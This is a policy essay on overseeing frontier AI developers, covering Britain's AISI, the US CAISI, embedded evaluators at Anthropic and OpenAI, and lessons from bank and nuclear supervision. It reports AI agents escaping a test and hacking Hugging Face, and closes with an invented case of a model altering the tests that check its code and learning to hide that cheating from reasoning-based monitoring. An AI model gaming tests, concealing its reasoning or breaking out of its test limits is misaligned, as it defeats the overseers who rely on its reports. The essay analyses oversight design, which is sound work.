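In October 2025 the British government showed little interest in giving AISI binding powers. When a member of the House of Lords asked about it, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*). This approach makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose model that causes harm before it reaches the market. In July 2026, according to Onwurah's letter, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

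By October 2026 the Commons committee was examining whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in preparation, would help with AI security risks. Its inquiry opened with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard last from AISI and senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee said it would use this evidence, including on how companies test for safety and report incidents, to judge the bill's proposed protections.

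The bill may do less for AISI than this suggests. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes tougher rules for essential services such as health and water, the inclusion of data centres, and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its summary mentions no power to inspect an AI model. On 18 November the committee still listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The list also included the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and of adequate protection for whistleblowers.

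The committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI to fill such gaps. Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, had already called for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

There is a good case for the split. The power to halt a release would be the closest regulatory equivalent of what Evans calls discipline, and it would change how companies talk to whoever holds it. An engineer who is happy to discuss a half-understood flaw with AISI's scientists might call a lawyer first if those scientists could block the product. With two bodies, AISI could keep its informal contacts while the regulator issued orders.

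But the regulator would need to understand what it was ordering. If AISI kept most of the specialists, the new body would start out as outmatched as Brazil's SEI. It could borrow AISI's findings, but companies would soon learn that whatever they told AISI might reach the regulator, and they would become somewhat less frank anyway. The two bodies would need a published rule on what information they share. The rule should require AISI to tell the regulator what it knows about an imminent danger, even if that means losing a company's trust.

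Cavanaugh and Camilleri would broaden AISI's own role instead. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that evaluate AI systems, by maintaining Inspect as a common standard and setting requirements for firms seeking sensitive public contracts. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Evans would call this midwifery, and it might give AISI allies other than the frontier companies. It would also give AISI an industry to protect. Many evaluators earn their fees from the developers they evaluate, and officials who had spent years promoting these firms might be slow to criticise poor work. The conflict-of-interest rules would also need revision. Hogarth sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, although it was outside AISI's scope at the time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Faculty as part of the industry they want AISI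 to support.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out two passages of the letter to senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, contains the text of their exchange. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving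 faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

An agency that had fallen under the industry's influence might not have written this letter. But the passages Burnham read name no company, and a warning about the whole industry harms no developer more than its rivals. The warning was not especially unwelcome to the companies either. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and he told the MPs that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AISI would publish a damaging finding about one company's product. The cyber measurements may be the more valuable contribution, because they gave ministers something to compare with what the chief executives told them.

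The letter also suited Burnham, who planned to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency. He asked AISI to publish it, and used stronger language than the directors had, telling MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". A prime minister with other priorities could have left the letter unpublished, because AISI is a directorate of a government department and no statute guarantees it the right to speak publicly.

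For now, political favour brings AISI money. The latest Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, although the announcement did not break down the sum. AISI has been less attentive to Parliament. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then known, complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. This was careless, because MPs would be useful allies if a later government lost interest in AISI.

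### The director's post in Washington

CAISSI has already had to work without secure political support. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then called CAISI, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ on how far the appointment had gone. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the director as "hired and then fired". In Mitchell's account, Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked somebody else. An earlier version of Mitchell's story described Burns as leaving the agency, which suggests that his status was confusing even at the time.

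His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall was a plausible choice, and a department may change its mind about a candidate, but the timing invites suspicion. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mitchell's sources do not say that this was why Burns lost the job, and the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. By then the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

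Burns had much the same background as the people AISI has deliberately recruited. In Britain, such experience counts as expertise, and there are rules for the shares that may come with it. South Korea's president went further and put former company executives in charge of AI policy. If the US administration treated the same experience as a sign of disloyalty, it identified no shares to sell or decisions to stay out of. This difference matters for recruitment because researchers can follow a conflict-of-interest rule but can't control the administration's current opinion of a former employer.

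Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In April, the department had called him simply the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November the post was still open.

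Fall held the post for a fifth of the average tenure that Evans took as a sign of declining coherence in India's petrochemical industry. CAISI's staff may still be excellent, but a new recruit cannot know who will be in charge in a few months or what that person will want.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In American car safety, by contrast, government researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards. Once a result is public, neither the manufacturer nor a minister can easily suppress it. If an AI evaluation stays inside the government, Congress cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or someone withheld findings they disliked.

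In the autumn, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited by ABC News. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could make the agency more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

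The agency needs money. Its funding of $10 million a year is about a third of what it would cost to rent one South Korean team's GPUs for six months. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the agency more money and support. The company may sincerely want a competent tester, or it may prefer one federal body to several less predictable ones. Either way, an agency that relies for political support on the companies it tests is in the position that weakened SEI in Brazil.

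Evans's cases give the optimists some support. Park's economic officials worked under a dictator and benefited from his backing, so autonomy does not require distance from the head of government. But officials must be able to report bad news without losing their jobs. Closeness to the president also does not always help, and under Rhee it only weakened the civil service.

Unlike CAISSI, the White House also has influence over the companies. It interrupted AISI's access with a request, which no British official could have done to CAISSI. If it used that influence to get CAISSI's testers early access and then let them publish, the new arrangement would strengthen the agency. So far that seems unlikely. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

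An agency that loses its autonomy to politicians can also lose it to firms. A company that wants a lenient evaluation does not have to win over CAISI's scientists if it can persuade the people they report to. Even strict rules on shareholdings and recusal would not catch this, because they apply only to the testers. A legal duty to publish evaluations on a fixed schedule, with narrow exceptions for security, would at least make interference visible.

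## Stationing examiners inside AI companies

AISI and CAISI see what AI companies choose to show them, often when a model is nearly ready for release. A more ambitious proposal would give examiners continuing access to a company's staff, systems and plans, so that they could follow a model from the first training decisions onwards. This would be an extreme form of Evans's embeddedness, but it would make it harder for examiners to stay autonomous, because they would spend their working days among the people they examine.

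### What a permanent examiner could see

The proposal borrows from bank and nuclear regulation. Supervisors of large banks can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings, question staff and choose what to investigate. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors' powers matter more than where they work. Nuclear inspectors need to walk around the plant, but British bank supervisors generally don't work from the banks' offices.

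The main argument for stationing examiners inside AI companies is that they could catch problems earlier. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, even to help build the next one. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal them.

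A company can also prepare for a fixed test more easily than for an examiner who may ask for any log or memo. The cost of stationing examiners is manageable because only a handful of American companies build frontier AI.

But bank supervisors have widely accepted measures of risk, whereas AI examiners would have no agreed way to measure the safety of a frontier model. This is a reason to prefer examiners who can use their judgement over a rigid checklist. It also means the examiners would depend heavily on the company's engineers to explain what the evidence shows.

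Some supporters want private evaluators, not officials, to do this work at first. The government has too few specialists, and putting officials inside private companies would give politicians a lot of power over those companies, a serious worry after CAISSI's loss of independence. Engineers may also talk more freely to researchers they already know, although an examiner who is liked by the engineers may find it harder to accuse them of anything.

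### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace.

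OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
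|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of its team |
| **Money** | No fee for the autumn 2026 assessment; free use of Anthropic's models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| **Access** | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

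The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the reason for stationing examiners inside OpenAI. Transluce will study at least one such model, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the public and the government will read only about models that OpenAI has already released.

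Access to employees and their messages is restricted too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research is one of the two, but if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

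Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

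Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its researchers study the internal workings of models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This may make the models safer, but as a technical adviser, Goodfire is not much of a check on OpenAI.

Anthropic also pays an examiner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business Faculty, in which AISI's chair once held shares, will lead the project. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic is right to prefer this, because an evaluator with a large business built around one client has a great deal to lose by upsetting it.

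### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an embedded examiner can do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have produced the 80 percent figure without seeing how the company works.

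METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, and withholding it may even be good for safety. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, but readers still have to take its word for much of the argument.

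Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

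The point about authority is correct, but METR's record does not look like that of a captured organisation. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few responses and counted one missing answer as a "no". In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

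METR published these embarrassing findings, but in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR has not yet had to tell the company that a model was too dangerous to keep training, and if it does, it will have no power to make the company stop.

### Turning a contract into a duty

A law could give private evaluators firmer standing. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let AI companies pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

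That condition rules out the crudest form of bribery. It would not stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year, and evaluators would know this. Officials could also block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A bad training decision might not create an imminent risk for months.

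The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would presumably not need a company's goodwill to keep their posts, which would be the draft's largest improvement on the private agreements.

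### How knowledge can capture an examiner

Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes two routes to informational capture. A company can overwhelm the regulator with complex material or share only favorable evidence. The brief also describes cultural capture, in which officials come to see the industry's staff as colleagues or defer to their prestige.

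Embedding makes cultural capture more likely, but it can make selective disclosure harder. An examiner who reads internal messages may discover that half the safety team disagreed with a position that the company's prepared documents present as settled. The restrictions on Slack and conversation at OpenAI therefore matter more than they may seem to, because the assessors face the social pressure of working inside the company but have limited access to the informal knowledge that would justify placing them there.

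Full access would not remove the problem. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous, the people who ran the experiment usually have an explanation ready, and an examiner without her own laboratory has little basis for challenging it.

### Evidence from banks, courts and power stations

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), measured leniency by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same American banks. Banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the law makes the two take turns examining many of these banks at fixed intervals. Both apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank next, a difference between their ratings is unlikely to reflect the bank itself.

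Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also behaved differently depending on who examined them, reporting worse assets and holding more capital under federal examiners. State examiners' leniency seems to have been harmful, since it was associated with more bank failures. The researchers traced it partly to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy, and to some extent to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking.

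An AI examiner could easily be lenient for similar reasons. A government that counts on AI companies for growth, as Britain and South Korea do, may judge them gently even if every examiner is honest. The study also suggests that this could be detected by having two bodies take turns examining the same company. Any persistent gap between their findings would be visible, whereas a single permanent examiner's findings would have nothing to be compared with.

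The fear that examiners will be lenient to win future jobs also needs some qualification. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. These lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. If they had been going easy on defendants to win jobs at private law firms, those who later joined one should have had weaker results. Overall, the evidence suggested that they had stronger results, on measures such as the damages collected and whether criminal proceedings followed. Law firms apparently prefer to recruit lawyers who win hard cases.

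This is only partly reassuring. Future employers can admire the public result of a court case, but most of an embedded examiner's work is confidential. The lawyers also joined firms that defend companies, while an AI examiner's most obvious next employer is the company they examine. The Mila brief cites less favourable evidence that regulatory commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office.

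Von Knebel therefore recommends competitive pay and a gap of at least two years before regulators can work for a company they oversaw. The gap raises the pay needed to be competitive, because two years is a long time in AI and specialists who expect to be shut out of the best jobs will want compensation. An agency might do better to pay departing examiners for part of the gap than to shorten it.

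Nuclear power offers the longest experience with examiners who live near their work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at a plant and has long limited their stay at one site to seven years. Its managers also visit to check that the inspectors remain objective. Industry money need not compromise an examiner. Plant operators pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but they cannot choose their inspectors, withhold the fee after a bad report or decide where an inspector goes next.

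A seven-year term would be far too long in AI, where a company's methods can change completely in one year. Rotation also has drawbacks. A new examiner needs months to learn how a company's systems fit together, and with so few frontier companies, examiners would soon return to the one where they started. Overlapping terms would help new examiners learn the systems. Examining the same question at every company at once would help more, because an examiner who had seen how a rival handled it would be harder to put off with an inadequate answer.

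### An invented example

In an invented example, a company is training a model to write software, and the model sometimes cheats by altering the tests that check its code. Its written reasoning often reveals the plan, so managers decide to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. An examiner learns of this in the second week of a six-week training run. She worries that the model will learn to cheat without mentioning it. The company replies that the cheating rate has fallen from 8 percent to 1 percent, but it measures that rate by reading the model's reasoning, which the penalty has changed.

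Suppose first that she works for a nonprofit that has a private contract like those at OpenAI and would like it renewed. She asks for copies of the model from before and after the change. The company can decide whether to grant the request, and after ten days it offers her a summary instead. An engineer tells her privately that several colleagues had objected, but she cannot publish this because the company won't confirm it and she can't prove it another way. She appeals to executives and then to a committee of the board. They may well listen, because she has a good argument and the company doesn't want a model that deceives it. If they don't, the training run ends on schedule. The company uses the model only internally, so her public report cannot mention the result.

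Now suppose she works for a public agency that rotates its examiners, employs its own researchers and can halt a training run. She demands both copies of the model, and the company must supply them. The agency's researchers give each copy programming tasks that offer chances to cheat, then inspect the finished code and ignore the reasoning. The later model cheats 7 percent of the time. A colleague who moved from another company the previous year recalls that engineers there dropped the same penalty after a similar result. The agency orders the company to stop, go back to the earlier copy and train it without the penalty.

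The company loses three weeks and a large amount of computing time because of the order, and its engineers are more guarded with her afterwards. The agency could also fail, because a minister might press the director to withdraw the order, or the researchers might have left for better-paid jobs, leaving her with only the company's figure. If the new tests had shown a cheating rate of 1 percent, she would have been wrong, and the agency could have let the training run continue based on its own evidence.
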